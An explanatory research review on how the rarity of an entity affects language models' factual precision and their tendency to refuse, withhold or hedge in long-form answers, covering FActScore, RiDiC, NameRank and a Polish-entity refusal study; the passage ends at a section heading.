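# Entity rarity and abstention in long-form factual answers

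## Long-form answers, factual precision and abstention

Large language models are programs that learn to write from vast amounts of text. Many people use them as reference works through chatbots such as ChatGPT, asking for a page about a person or a company. How good that page is depends a great deal on the subject. Given the prompt "Tell me a bio of Mary I of England", one model wrote four sentences about the Tudor queen with hardly an error. Given the same prompt for John Estes, a much less famous name, a model wrote instead about William Estes, an American actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reproduces both answers and sets out what has become a common way of checking such texts.

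A model could handle John Estes better by replying that it has no information about him, or by keeping to the one or two things it can safely state. Both are forms of abstention, which means withholding all or part of an answer for lack of knowledge. The entity is the person, place, event or other thing a prompt asks about, and it is rare when it gets little attention in the world. Models make more errors on rarer entities. Finding out whether they also abstain more on them requires both a measure of accuracy for long answers and a way to tell when a model has withheld something.

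### Marking a long answer

A biography written by a language model nearly always contains both correct and incorrect information, whereas the answer to a trivia question is usually either right or wrong. Even a single sentence is often mixed. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported information, so they split each answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and had fact-checkers compare every one with English Wikipedia.

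For example, one sentence listed three television programmes in which the performer Ylona Garcia had supposedly appeared, and it was split into eight atomic facts. Wikipedia supported four of them, including that she had appeared in *ASAP* and that *ASAP* is a television show, but not her appearances in the other two programmes. The remaining two facts, that those programmes are television shows, were labelled "irrelevant" because they depended on the unsupported claims.

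The score itself is simple. Let *y* be an answer, *A<sub>y</sub>* its atomic facts and *C* the chosen source. Then

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of facts in } A_y}$$

and the score of a model *M* over a set of prompts *X* is the mean of *f* over the prompts that the model answers:

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\,[\,f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\,]$$

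Here *M<sub>x</sub>* is the model's answer to prompt *x*. FActScore estimates factual precision, the share of a model's statements that the source supports.

An answer about Marta Kovel, an invented chemist, might describe her as a Slovak chemist who was born in Košice in 1921 and won a state prize. That answer contains five atomic facts: nationality, profession, birthplace, birth year and prize. If the source supports only the first three, *f* is 3/5, or 0.6. If the model had left out the birth year and the prize, all three remaining facts would be supported and *f* would be 1.

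Refusals work differently, because the condition "*M<sub>x</sub>* responds" excludes them from the mean. Suppose the model also writes about a famous chemist, with *f* at 0.9, and about one more obscure than Kovel, with *f* at 0.3. Its score over the three prompts is 0.6. If it now refuses the most obscure prompt, the score rises to 0.75, although the other two answers are unchanged. Only the response ratio, the share of prompts that the model answers, reflects the refusal, falling from 3/3 to 2/3.

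Min and colleagues' human evaluation covered 183 people and three systems of the time: InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that hardly ever refused; ChatGPT; and PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine attached. Their breakdown of the labels also gives the score each system would get if a refusal counted as zero.

| System | Response ratio | Atomic facts per answer | FActScore | Score with refusals as zero |
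|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% | 42.3% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% | 64.9% |

ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT shrinks from about 16 points to about 8 when refusals are counted as zero instead of left out. Neither method is correct, because counting refusals as zero gives "I don't know" the same score as a completely fabricated answer, while leaving them out rewards a model for declining hard questions.

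The number of facts per answer matters for the same reason. In a larger automated run on 500 people, GPT-4 and ChatGPT were about equally precise, but GPT-4 stated 61 facts per answer and ChatGPT 37. Two small open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored around 40%, but Alpaca never refused and stated 17 facts per answer, while Vicuna refused 9% of prompts and stated 46. Precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. The accurate answer on Mary I never explains how she got back into the line of succession, a major omission in an account of a queen's life. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside the score.

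Two features of the measurement matter particularly for rare entities. First, a fact counts as supported only if Wikipedia supports it, and Wikipedia may have little on obscure people. When the researchers took 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's answers about rare and very rare people and searched the whole web, they found support for 3. Thin coverage therefore explains some of the apparent error, probably a small part, though 30 facts is a small sample. Second, because human checking cost about four dollars an answer, the researchers built an automated estimator that retrieves passages from the entity's Wikipedia page and has a language model judge each fact true or false. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score, partly because facts wrongly judged true offset facts wrongly judged false. Its verdict on any single fact is therefore less reliable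 than its average score.

### Refusing, leaving out and hedging

In a refusal, the model declines the whole prompt, as in "I have no information about this person". In claim withholding, the model answers but leaves out claims it would probably get wrong. Refusals are easy to count, but withholding can't be identified from the answer alone. A biography may be short because the model left out doubtful claims or because it writes short biographies of everyone. Telling these apart requires comparing the answer with what the same model would otherwise have written.

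Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, asked two versions of one model for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show. The ordinary version described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The other version, which they had trained with a penalty for false facts, said only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets. This answer still gets the medium wrong, but it leaves out the invented dog and boy.

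A model can also withhold only part of a claim. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, use the example of a sentence giving Amelia Earhart's nationality, profession and exact date of birth. A model may be unsure of the day but quite sure of the year. Refusing the prompt would lose the whole sentence, and deleting the birth date would also lose the year. Writing "born in 1897" omits only the doubtful part. FActScore weights every atomic fact equally, whether vague or exact, so a model can raise its precision by becoming vaguer. Goren and colleagues therefore also measure how much information an answer retains, by estimating how far each claim narrows down the set of people it could describe.

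Hedging differs from abstention because a hedged answer, such as "he may have been born in 1921", still makes a claim but marks it as uncertain. Papers disagree on whether to count it as abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusal to answer but treats it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty. It classes "I can't answer the question, but I suppose..." as partial abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain when they should, instructs its automatic judge to count "I am not sure" as abstaining. By contrast, the grading instructions in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) treat an answer that first voices doubt and then names something as committed to what it names. *MetaFaith* (2025) rates the assertiveness of statements such as "it may have been Rob Reiner"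 from 0 to 1 and gives 1.0 to an answer that dodges the question, so a refusal and a hedge get very different scores.

A model that habitually writes "I'm not certain, but" would thus count as cautious under one set of rules and committed under another, with the same text. It is cleaner to use "abstention" only when the claim is absent, not when it is hedged. This distinction needs care because a rule that filters out refusals, as in FActScore, can miss a remark inside an answer. When PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore's life "is not well-documented", FActScore's annotators marked this as an unsupported fact.

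Ignoring hedges would lose a good deal if models hedged often and accurately, but the ten models tested in *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did neither. *UNCLE* asked them for paragraphs covering set points, such as a film's director and running time, and told them to express uncertainty wherever they were unsure. It counted a point as unknown to a model if the model failed the matching short question all five times. In long answers, no model voiced uncertainty on more than 6% of its unknown points. GPT-4 did so most often, yet only 14% of the points on which it expressed doubt were unknown to it by this test. The test is lenient, since one lucky answer in five makes a point "known", but that could hardly account for figures so low. *LoGU* (2024), an earlier attempt to train models to hedge better in long answers, calls these faults uncertainty suppression, when a model fails to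 voice its doubts, and uncertainty misalignment, when it voices them in the wrong places.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Much of the work on abstention training began with short questions. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an example. The researchers put each trivia question from the TriviaQA dataset ten times to Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta. If all ten replies were correct, they counted the question as known and used one of those replies as the training target. Otherwise, the target was a stock refusal beginning "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". Plain fine-tuning on these pairs made the model refuse questions that it could answer, as well as ones it couldn't. With the best of their methods, the model gave a correct answer or a warranted refusal on 79% of test questions.

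The labels partly explain that side effect. Under the strict version of the rule, a question that the model gets right nine times in ten is labelled unknown. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) adds that two questions may have very similar representations inside the model while the training target is an answer for one and "I don't know" for the other; training on such pairs pushes the model towards refusing both.

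However, the choice of which questions to relabel affects when the model refuses. Kang and colleagues trained two models on equal numbers of "I don't know" targets. One model, whose targets were on questions that the original model tended to miss, refused more often as test questions became less familiar. The other model's refusals did not vary with familiarity, because its targets had not either.

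The main version of *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to hedge rather than refuse. The training target keeps the correct answer and adds "I am sure" if the model had got the question right, or "I am unsure" if it had not. Later accounts, including *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), describe R-Tuning with "I don't know" as the target, so a model described as R-Tuned may have learned either to hedge or to refuse.

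It is hard to predict how any of this affects a biography. A trivia question requires one decision about whether to answer, but a biography requires dozens, since the model may have learned a person's profession but not their birthplace. The ideal training target would include only the familiar parts, but Kang and colleagues point out that such targets can be expensive to collect, whereas it is easy to replace a one-line answer with "I don't know".

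A model's accuracy on a fact also depends on whether the question is asked alone or as part of a longer request. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 small models 3,000 factual questions, both singly and in groups of five within a longer request. Almost all the models did better on single questions. Within the long requests, accuracy fell from 51% on the first fact to 30% on the fifth. A fixed question order could explain some of that decline if easier questions tended to come first, but it could not explain why models did better on the same questions asked alone. Researchers who label a fact "known" because a model answers a short question correctly may therefore overestimate the model's accuracy on that fact in the middle of a paragraph.

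Errors also came in runs. After three wrong facts in a row, accuracy on the next was 24%. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as earlier errors causing later ones. But part of the effect must be that a model that gets three facts about a topic wrong probably has little information about it, especially since half of their topics came from Wikipedia's least-viewed pages.

There is less direct evidence on whether training transfers between short and long answers. Yang and colleagues report that training on long answers improved how models expressed uncertainty in short ones, but training on short answers did not help with long ones. They trained models to hedge, and training them to refuse might transfer differently.

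A model that has learned from trivia questions to say "I don't know" might refuse outright to write biographies of obscure people, including some that it could partly write. It might instead leave out individual claims it doubts, or go on writing as before, since a request for a biography looks nothing like the questions it trained on. Does the model abstain when entities are rare? If so, is it responding to the facts it lacks, or only to a name that looks odd or unfamiliar?

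## How rarity is measured and how errors rise with it

Researchers usually measure an entity's rarity by pageviews, the number of times people open its Wikipedia page. Pageviews are public and cover every entity with a page, but they measure popularity, the attention an entity gets in the world. A language model learns from text, so its knowledge should depend more directly on exposure, the amount of text about the entity in its training data. Popularity and exposure often go together, but things that many people use and few write about have high popularity and low exposure.

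### Popularity, exposure and their stand-ins

Measuring exposure directly requires access to the training data and software that identifies which entity each mention refers to. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) did this on a large scale in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. Developers of commercial models keep their training data private, so outsiders have to use stand-ins. Besides pageviews, these include the number of Wikipedia pages that link to the entity's page, the page's length and number of edits, and the number of statements about the entity in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database of structured facts.

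*WildHallucinations* (2024), a test of free-form answers about some 8,000 entities, measures rarity by the perplexity of an entity's name, meaning how improbable that string of characters is under a particular language model. Perplexity is closer to a measure of the model's familiarity with the name than of the entity's popularity, but it also depends on spelling. "John Estes" combines a very common first name with an ordinary-looking surname, so a model might assign it a fairly high probability even if the training data contained nothing about the man.

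In FActScore, Min and colleagues measured each person's frequency by the number of mentions in Wikipedia, from Kandpal and colleagues' data, or the number of pageviews, whichever was larger. They kept the larger because entity-linking software misses mentions and page titles sometimes fail to match, so either count can be too low. This value puts a person in one of five bands, with cut-offs at 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. People below 100 are "very rare", those from 100 up to 1,000 are "rare", and those at 100,000 or above are "very frequent". Min and colleagues describe the result as frequency in pre-training corpora, but it mixes how often people are mentioned with how often their pages are viewed, and it counts mentions only in Wikipedia. Someone with 50 mentions and 5,000 views falls in the same band as someone with 5,000 mentions and 50 views, although a model's training data probably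 contains much more about the second person.

Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, used pageviews alone and set the tier boundaries differently. Their dataset, RiDiC, contains 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. Within each class, they ranked every entity with an English Wikipedia page from most to least viewed in 2024, then split the ranking into a head, torso and tail that each received a third of the class's views. Views are so concentrated that the head is tiny. For rivers, it contains 81 entities, including the Yangtze and the Rio Grande, which together received as many views as the tens of thousands of rivers in the tail, such as the River Yare and the Pequonnock.

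These tiers are meaningful only within a class. Car pages averaged about 47,000 views in 2024 and river pages about 1,500, so an obscure car's page may get far more views than a fairly well-known river's. Comparing tail cars with tail rivers therefore doesn't hold popularity constant.

The choice of stand-in also changes which entities count as rare. Braslavski and colleagues compared the English and Chinese pageviews of the same entities and found correlations of 0.62 for rivers, 0.60 for cars and only 0.16 for disasters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Readers of the two editions probably follow different earthquakes and storms. Measures from the English edition agreed better with each other, with correlations of 0.73 between page edits and views for cars and 0.68 between incoming links and views for disasters. Even with correlations this high, many entities would change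 tier under a different measure.

All the page-based measures require an entity to have a Wikipedia page, and checking an answer requires a reasonably full one. Only about one in ten rivers in Wikidata has an English page, and Braslavski and colleagues left out pages shorter than 200 characters and "stubs", which editors have marked as incomplete. Even the rarest entities in such a study are therefore ones that somebody thought worth an article. Most private individuals, such as a job applicant an employer might look up, are rarer than any of them.

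### What predicts whether models recognise a name

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, first measured whether models recognise an entity and then looked for quantities that predict recognition. Their test, NameRank, covers 4,685 entities, including mathematics-olympiad medallists, computer scientists, chefs, podcasts and programming tools. They asked 36 models about each entity, giving its name and a short description, such as a professor's field and university, and told the models to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise it. A separate model compared each answer with a reference text. An answer counted as recognition only if it contained at least one specific, correct fact that nobody could guess or work out from the description.

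An entity's score is the share of the 36 models that recognised it. Invented people scored 0.02 or less, so lucky guesses add very little to the score. A model needs to give only one correct fact to count as recognising an entity, so a high score doesn't mean that a model could write an accurate page about it.

Citation counts only weakly predicted whether models recognised a researcher. Among 603 researchers with between 500 and 30,000 citations, raw citations and the h-index (which combines a researcher's output and citations) each explained 22% of the variance in recognition, and together they explained 28%. Recognition still rose clearly with h-index. On average, 18% of models recognised a researcher in the lowest tenth by h-index, against 60% in the highest tenth. The limits on citations probably weaken the relationship somewhat, because they exclude unknown and extremely famous researchers,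 whose recognition would be easiest to predict.

Much of the remaining variance seems to depend on how much text is associated with a name. Faculty at MIT and Berkeley scored higher than faculty at San Diego and Irvine with similar citation counts, which Li and Shi attribute to the larger volume of English text around MIT and Berkeley. Being listed among many authors does little to raise a score. Engineers credited on the DeepSeek-V3 report averaged 0.10, compared with 0.40 for working researchers. Tools also tended to score higher than their makers. For example, the software library Tianshou scored 0.78, and its author, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22.

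One website in the sample monitored appointments for US visas and had a peak audience of nearly a million. It scored 0.39, half the score of nanoGPT, a programming project with a far smaller audience. Despite its popularity, the site was rarely named in text. Li and Shi suggest that people told each other what it did without passing on its name.

Wikipedia's daily pageview records allowed a closer look at news events. For 258 events from 2021 to 2023, peak daily pageviews explained 34% of the variance in recognition, and how long attention lasted added less than 5 percentage points. Li and Shi suggest that people write most of the documents naming an event while interest is at its highest. If they are right, pageviews predict knowledge because people read and write about an event at the same time. Pageviews would then be a usable but loose proxy for exposure, and a model may be able to state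 much more about one entity than about another with equal pageviews.

### Precision from the famous to the obscure

The first evidence that models make more errors on rare entities came from short questions. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy was highly correlated with how often the relevant entity appeared in pre-training data, as did Mallen and colleagues (2023) in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. Both groups also reported that accuracy depended much less on rarity when a model could retrieve documents before answering.

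Precision also fell steeply in long answers. In Min and colleagues' human evaluation, ChatGPT's factual precision dropped from 80% to 16% as the people it described became rarer. These figures are rough because each of the five rarity bands holds only about 37 of the 183 people, but a 64-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Retrieval helped less than it had with short questions. PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine, lost half its precision across the same bands.

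One possible reason is that PerplexityAI copied search results that were irrelevant to the prompt. About a quarter of its biographies contained irrelevant sentences, compared with about 1% of ChatGPT's. A search for an obscure person is more likely to return pages about somebody else.

Both systems date from the early days of chatbots. Braslavski and colleagues tested GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 flagship, and two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The table gives the factual precision of answers in English, measured against the entity's Wikipedia page.

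| Class | Model | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | Llama | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| | Qwen | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Disasters | Llama | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| | Qwen | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| | GPT-5 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Cars | Llama | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| | Qwen | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Precision falls from head to torso and from torso to tail in every row, even though the models wrote nearly as many facts about tail entities as about head ones. From head to tail, the small models lose between 40% and 57% of their precision, while GPT-5, a stronger model, loses between 18% and 32%. Even so, between 37% and 50% of GPT-5's statements about tail entities were unsupported. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, checked the statements, so the order of the tiers is more reliable than the absolute precision levels.

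GPT-5's scores fell less with rarity in Chinese. On disasters it scored 0.45, 0.47 and 0.39 from head to tail. But the tiers are based on English pageviews, which for disasters are almost unrelated to Chinese pageviews, and automatic checking is less reliable in Chinese. The smaller drop may therefore come partly from a poor measure of rarity. The poor measure can't fully explain it, since Llama's precision on disasters still fell from 0.48 to 0.27.

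### When precision falls with popularity

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) report a result in the opposite direction. They asked models to list everything they knew about a subject as short statements, each giving one property and its value. They then checked the statements against the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages, measuring precision (the share of statements that these documents supported) and recall (the share of facts in the documents that the model had stated). They tested three models on 600 entities, which they sorted by the number of statements Wikidata had about each.

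| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| | Recall | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| | Recall | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| | Recall | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

DeepSeek V3.2 fits the pattern in RiDiC. GPT-5.4's answers include more of the available facts about popular entities, but a larger share of their statements is unsupported. Each figure is based on about 500 sampled statements, so the margin of error is roughly four points either way. GPT-5.4's seven-point fall from the lowest band to the highest is modest but probably real.

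The prompt helps explain this. Giordano and Razniewski told the models that a very popular subject might have 50 to 100 facts or more and a less popular one perhaps 5 or 10, and that they should return an empty list for a subject they did not know. A model that follows these instructions stops early on an obscure subject, before reaching the facts it would have got wrong. By contrast, a request for a biography encourages a model to write a full page about anyone.

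A model might know 8 facts about an obscure village and 60 about a large city. If it writes 30 statements on each and uses the facts it knows first, its precision is 8/30, or 0.27, for the village and 1 for the city. If it chooses its own length, it might write 10 statements on the village, 8 of them right, and 90 on the city, 60 of them right. Precision is then 0.80 for the village and 0.67 for the city, so it falls with popularity. Recall in this second case rises with popularity, from 0.40 for the village to 0.60 for the city, if the reference documents hold 20 facts about the village and 100 about the city. The model knows the same facts in both cases, so the reversal in precision comes only from how much it wrote.

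Other results in *Beyond Questions* support this explanation. When Giordano and Razniewski raised the number of facts the prompt suggested, GPT-5.4's precision fell from 66% to 52–55%, while recall rose from 21% to about 27%. Something similar happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 when they changed its reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through before answering. At low effort, it left 90 of 500 entities blank and wrote 11 statements per entity with 71% precision. At high effort, it left 15 blank and wrote 23 statements per entity, and precision fell to 54%.

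Models also differed in how well they followed the instruction to return nothing. Given 100 invented subjects, such as the "Valdora Strait", GPT-5.4 listed facts for 22, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. Llama 4 Scout wrote about seven statements for each of those 91. Producing a short list for almost any name, real or not, could well give a model the flat curve that Llama 4 Scout has in the table.

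The reference documents may account for some of GPT-5.4's decline too. Twenty web pages can't cover everything written about a popular entity, so they may not support a true but minor fact. In Giordano and Razniewski's main experiment, with 20 models, the automatic judge rated 44% of statements as neither supported nor contradicted, and only 7% as contradicted. But DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose with popularity under the same procedure, so gaps in the references can't explain the whole pattern. Even the entities in the lowest band were not very obscure, since every entity in the test had at least ten Wikidata statements and an article of at least 2,000 characters.

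### Could the measurement create the gradient?

Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 unsupported facts about rare people and confirmed 3, a result that can be used to estimate how much thin Wikipedia pages lower the scores. If a tenth of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about the rarest people were true, its precision on them would rise from 16% to about 24%. Because the sample is small, the real share could be about a quarter, which would put precision just under 40%, still only about half of the 80% that ChatGPT reached on the best-known people.

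Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found larger gaps in coverage. Three annotators who could freely use the internet checked 786 facts from biographies. FActScore's automatic checker agreed with their majority verdict on only 70% of the facts, mainly because it consults a single Wikipedia page. For example, the page on the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, so the checker rejects a correct statement about who directed it, even though the film's own page would confirm it. Such gaps can also affect famous people, so they make measured errors rise with rarity only if they are more common for rare entities.

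Braslavski and colleagues' data allow a more direct test because the team checked the same answers again with pages from a Wikipedia search added to the evidence. The extra pages sometimes made a clear difference. For example, one GPT-5 sentence about Tropical Storm Edouard contained four facts. The storm's own page supported one, the search results supported two more, and a page linking to the storm's page supported the fourth.

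Over the whole dataset, adding search results nearly halved the gap between GPT-5's head and tail scores, from 0.24 to 0.13 for rivers, from 0.25 to 0.14 for disasters and from 0.14 to 0.08 for cars. The gap narrowed because the head scores dropped by 8 to 12 points, while the tail scores barely moved and fell slightly for disasters and cars. The narrowing is therefore weak evidence that thin pages cause much of the gradient. New evidence can occasionally contradict the old, but a drop that large more likely comes from the checker, which reads only five paragraphs per fact and may have received less relevant ones when there were more to choose from. The small models' tail scores did rise, by 1 to 5 points, which is probably a better guide to how much thin pages matter.

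Braslavski and colleagues also compared the river lengths in the answers with Wikidata, so a short Wikipedia page could not make a correct figure look wrong. GPT-5's typical error (root mean square) was 51 km for head rivers and 99 km for tail rivers, while Llama's was 84 km and 223 km. Popular rivers are generally longer, so the same error in kilometres is usually a larger share of a tail river's length. As a percentage of the true length, Llama's average error rose from about 7% in the head to 63% in the tail. GPT-5's was 10% in the head, 4% in the torso and 17% in the tail. Wikidata has mistakes too, including a Chicago River length of 1.6 miles instead of 156, but Llama's increase is so large that missing reference text is unlikely to explain the gradient.

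Shared names can distort the score in either direction. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, gave five models Wikipedia passages retrieved for names that several people share, and asked for a biography. One model described a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936, swam at the Olympics and died in 1970. The swimmer died in 2022, and the Dick Hanley who died in 1970 was an American football coach. The paragraph still gets a perfect FActScore because each fact has support somewhere in Wikipedia. Chiang and Lee then required all the facts about one apparent person to match a single page. In their human evaluation, this lowered Llama-13b-chat's score from 94.8% to 78.4% and ChatGPT's from 98.3% to 92.1%.

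Braslavski and colleagues point out that duplicate names are more common among less popular entities; English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers. A checker that accepts support from any page would therefore tend to overrate answers about rare entities, so errors would rise more steeply with rarity than measured. Chiang and Lee's results aren't broken down by rarity, so we can't use them to estimate the difference.

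The bias reverses when claims are checked only against the intended entity's page, as in FActScore's automatic version. An accurate account of a better-known namesake then counts as a series of errors. These errors come from confusing two people, and the model might have described the right one accurately if the prompt had included a profession or a date.

Min and colleagues also found lower precision in the later parts of biographies for all three systems they tested. If models wrote longer answers about rare people, this alone could make errors rise with rarity, but the models in RiDiC did not write longer answers about tail entities. The effect of length is also fairly small in a stronger model. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of the 183 people in FActScore, precision fell from 94.5% to 90.5% as the length rose from about 100 to 500 words.

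They attribute the decline to the model running out of facts it has learned well. The main rival explanation is that early mistakes lead to later ones, which is how Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpreted the runs of errors in their small models. To test this, Zhao and colleagues made the first sentence of each biography false, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The rest of the biography was 91.2% accurate after the false opening and 90.8% accurate after the original. For GPT-4o, at least, running out of facts looks like the better explanation. It would also connect length with rarity, because a model should run out sooner on a subject that appears rarely in its training data.

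Accuracy also seems to fall much less steeply with rarity for GPT-4o than it did for ChatGPT. GPT-4o averaged 90.5%. If the five bands are about equal in size and it answered nearly every prompt, it must have scored at least 52% on the rarest band, even if it scored perfectly on the other four. ChatGPT scored 16% on that band. Part of the improvement must come from the checker, since Zhao and colleagues' version searches Google when Wikipedia offers no support. GPT-4o may also have refused some of the hardest prompts, in which case the 52% minimum no longer holds.

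FActScore leaves refusals out of the average, so ChatGPT's 16% precision on rare people covers only those it wrote about. If it mostly refused to write about the least-known people, its precision would probably have been even lower without refusals. Refusals are therefore unlikely to have caused the fall in precision with rarity, and may well have made it look smaller.

They make comparisons between models less reliable, however, because when two models have the same knowledge, the one that declines more often can score higher. When Giordano and Razniewski asked GPT-5.4 about 100 people, it returned an empty list for 32. Its precision on people was 69%, similar to its precision on other subjects, but its recall was only 13.5%.

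## Refusals and omitted claims in released models

Some released models refuse more often when asked about obscure entities than about famous ones, but many never refuse. Among those that do, the refusal rate also depends on the kind of subject and the wording of the prompt. There is much less evidence that models leave doubtful claims out of the answers they write.

### How models pick up the habit of refusing

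ChatGPT refused to write 14.2% of the biographies that Min and colleagues requested, while InstructGPT refused only 0.5%. This is probably because, as they suggest, OpenAI had not trained InstructGPT to refuse. Their automated run on 500 other people supports this explanation because it included several open models whose fine-tuning data is partly known.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Prompts refused |
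|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B, 13B and 65B | InstructGPT's answers | 0% |
| Dolly 12B | Answers written by people | 0% |
| Oasst-pythia 12B | Answers written by people | 0% |
| Vicuna 7B | ChatGPT's answers | 9.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | ChatGPT's answers | 23.4% |
| MPT Chat 7B | A mixture including ChatGPT's answers | 11.2% |
| StableLM-tuned 7B | A mixture including ChatGPT's and GPT-4's answers | 33.4% |

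All the models trained on ChatGPT's answers refused some prompts, and none of the others did. Alpaca and Vicuna were both built on Meta's LLaMA, and their 7B versions had about the same factual precision, but only Vicuna refused. A difference in knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the refusals, which Vicuna probably learned from ChatGPT's answers.

ChatGPT may well have refused where it lacked information, but a smaller model that copies its refusals may not refuse often enough, because it lacks information about many more people. StableLM refused a third of the prompts, more than any other model in the run, but only about 17% of the facts in the biographies it did write were supported. The larger Vicuna was more accurate than the smaller one and refused more than twice as often. These figures are averages over famous and obscure people, so they show where refusals come from but not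 whether they become more common with rarity.

### Gemma's refusals on Polish people and cities

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports a more recent test that covers the whole range of popularity. It used 1,200 real Polish entities, with 300 each of athletes, writers, musicians and cities. Brzezinka divided the candidates in each group into deciles by Polish Wikipedia page views over 12 months and took 30 from each decile.

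He then added 60 invented names per group. There is nothing to know about these names, so any specific answer must be made up. They follow the rules of Polish word formation, and he searched for each one to check that it didn't belong to anybody. He also matched them to the real names in number of tokens, the fragments into which a model splits text, so that a model couldn't pick them out by length.

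The prompts asked, in Polish, "Who is X?" or "What is X?" and told the model to answer in one sentence. They are more like trivia questions than requests for a biography.

Brzezinka tested refusals in four models on 240 of the real entities and 80 of the invented ones, with five answers for each. Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, refused in 533 of its 1,200 answers on real entities (44%) and 246 of its 400 answers on invented ones (62%). Bielik-11B and PLLuM-12B, both built for Polish, and Qwen3-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, never refused. He counted refusals with a list of typical phrases. A check of all the answers on real entities with a language model found 542 refusals, close to his count of 533.

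The other three models were wrong often enough to justify many refusals. Qwen3-14B answered correctly most of the time for only 7 of the 240 real entities, and PLLuM-12B for 25. Bielik-11B's accuracy rose from 6% in the least-viewed decile to 68% in the most-viewed, but it still answered in the least-viewed decile.

The clearest evidence that Gemma's refusals depend on rarity comes from an older set of athletes, with 42 names in each group.

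| Athletes | Refused by Gemma-4-12B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 24% | 14–39% |
| Obscure but real | 81% | 67–90% |
| Invented | 64% | 49–77% |

The intervals are wide, and the gap between obscure and invented athletes could be chance, but the gap between well-known and obscure athletes is far too large for that. Gemma refused most of the time on unknown names but still described 15 of the 42 invented athletes.

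The newer set also suggests that Gemma refused more often in the lower deciles, although the evidence is indirect. Brzezinka used a language model to mark the answers right or wrong, and it marked most of Gemma's refusals as right. Gemma's score was roughly flat across the deciles, even though its accuracy when it did answer rose from 0% in the lowest decile to 25% in the highest. The score could only stay flat if more refusals in the lower deciles made up for the wrong answers there.

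Marking refusals as right also made Gemma look much more accurate than it was. Its error rate appeared to be 60%, but it was 90% when Brzezinka counted only the entities it answered. Refusing prevented some errors, but Gemma was still right most of the time on only 13 of the 149 real entities it answered.

Refusals depended on the type of entity as well as its rarity. Gemma refused in 58% of its answers about real athletes, 64% about writers and 52% about musicians, but only 3% about cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a general caution about biographies, in addition to any effect of Gemma's knowledge of the subject.

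Greater knowledge of the cities doesn't explain why Gemma refused to answer on only 3% of them. The cities may be better known overall than the other groups, since each group has its own deciles, but Gemma must have been mostly wrong about roughly 40 or more of them. It answered on nearly all of the 60 real cities in the test and was mostly right about only 13 entities of any kind.

The form of the question may have contributed to the difference of about 50 points in refusal rate between people and cities. "X is a town in Poland" is an easy sentence to write about any Polish-looking place name, whereas a sentence about a person usually needs at least a profession. Even so, a gap this large means that comparing refusal rates across different kinds of entity can be very misleading. If a sample of rare entities contains more people than a sample of popular ones, refusals will seem to rise with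 rarity even if popularity has no effect.

### When the prompt invites "unknown"

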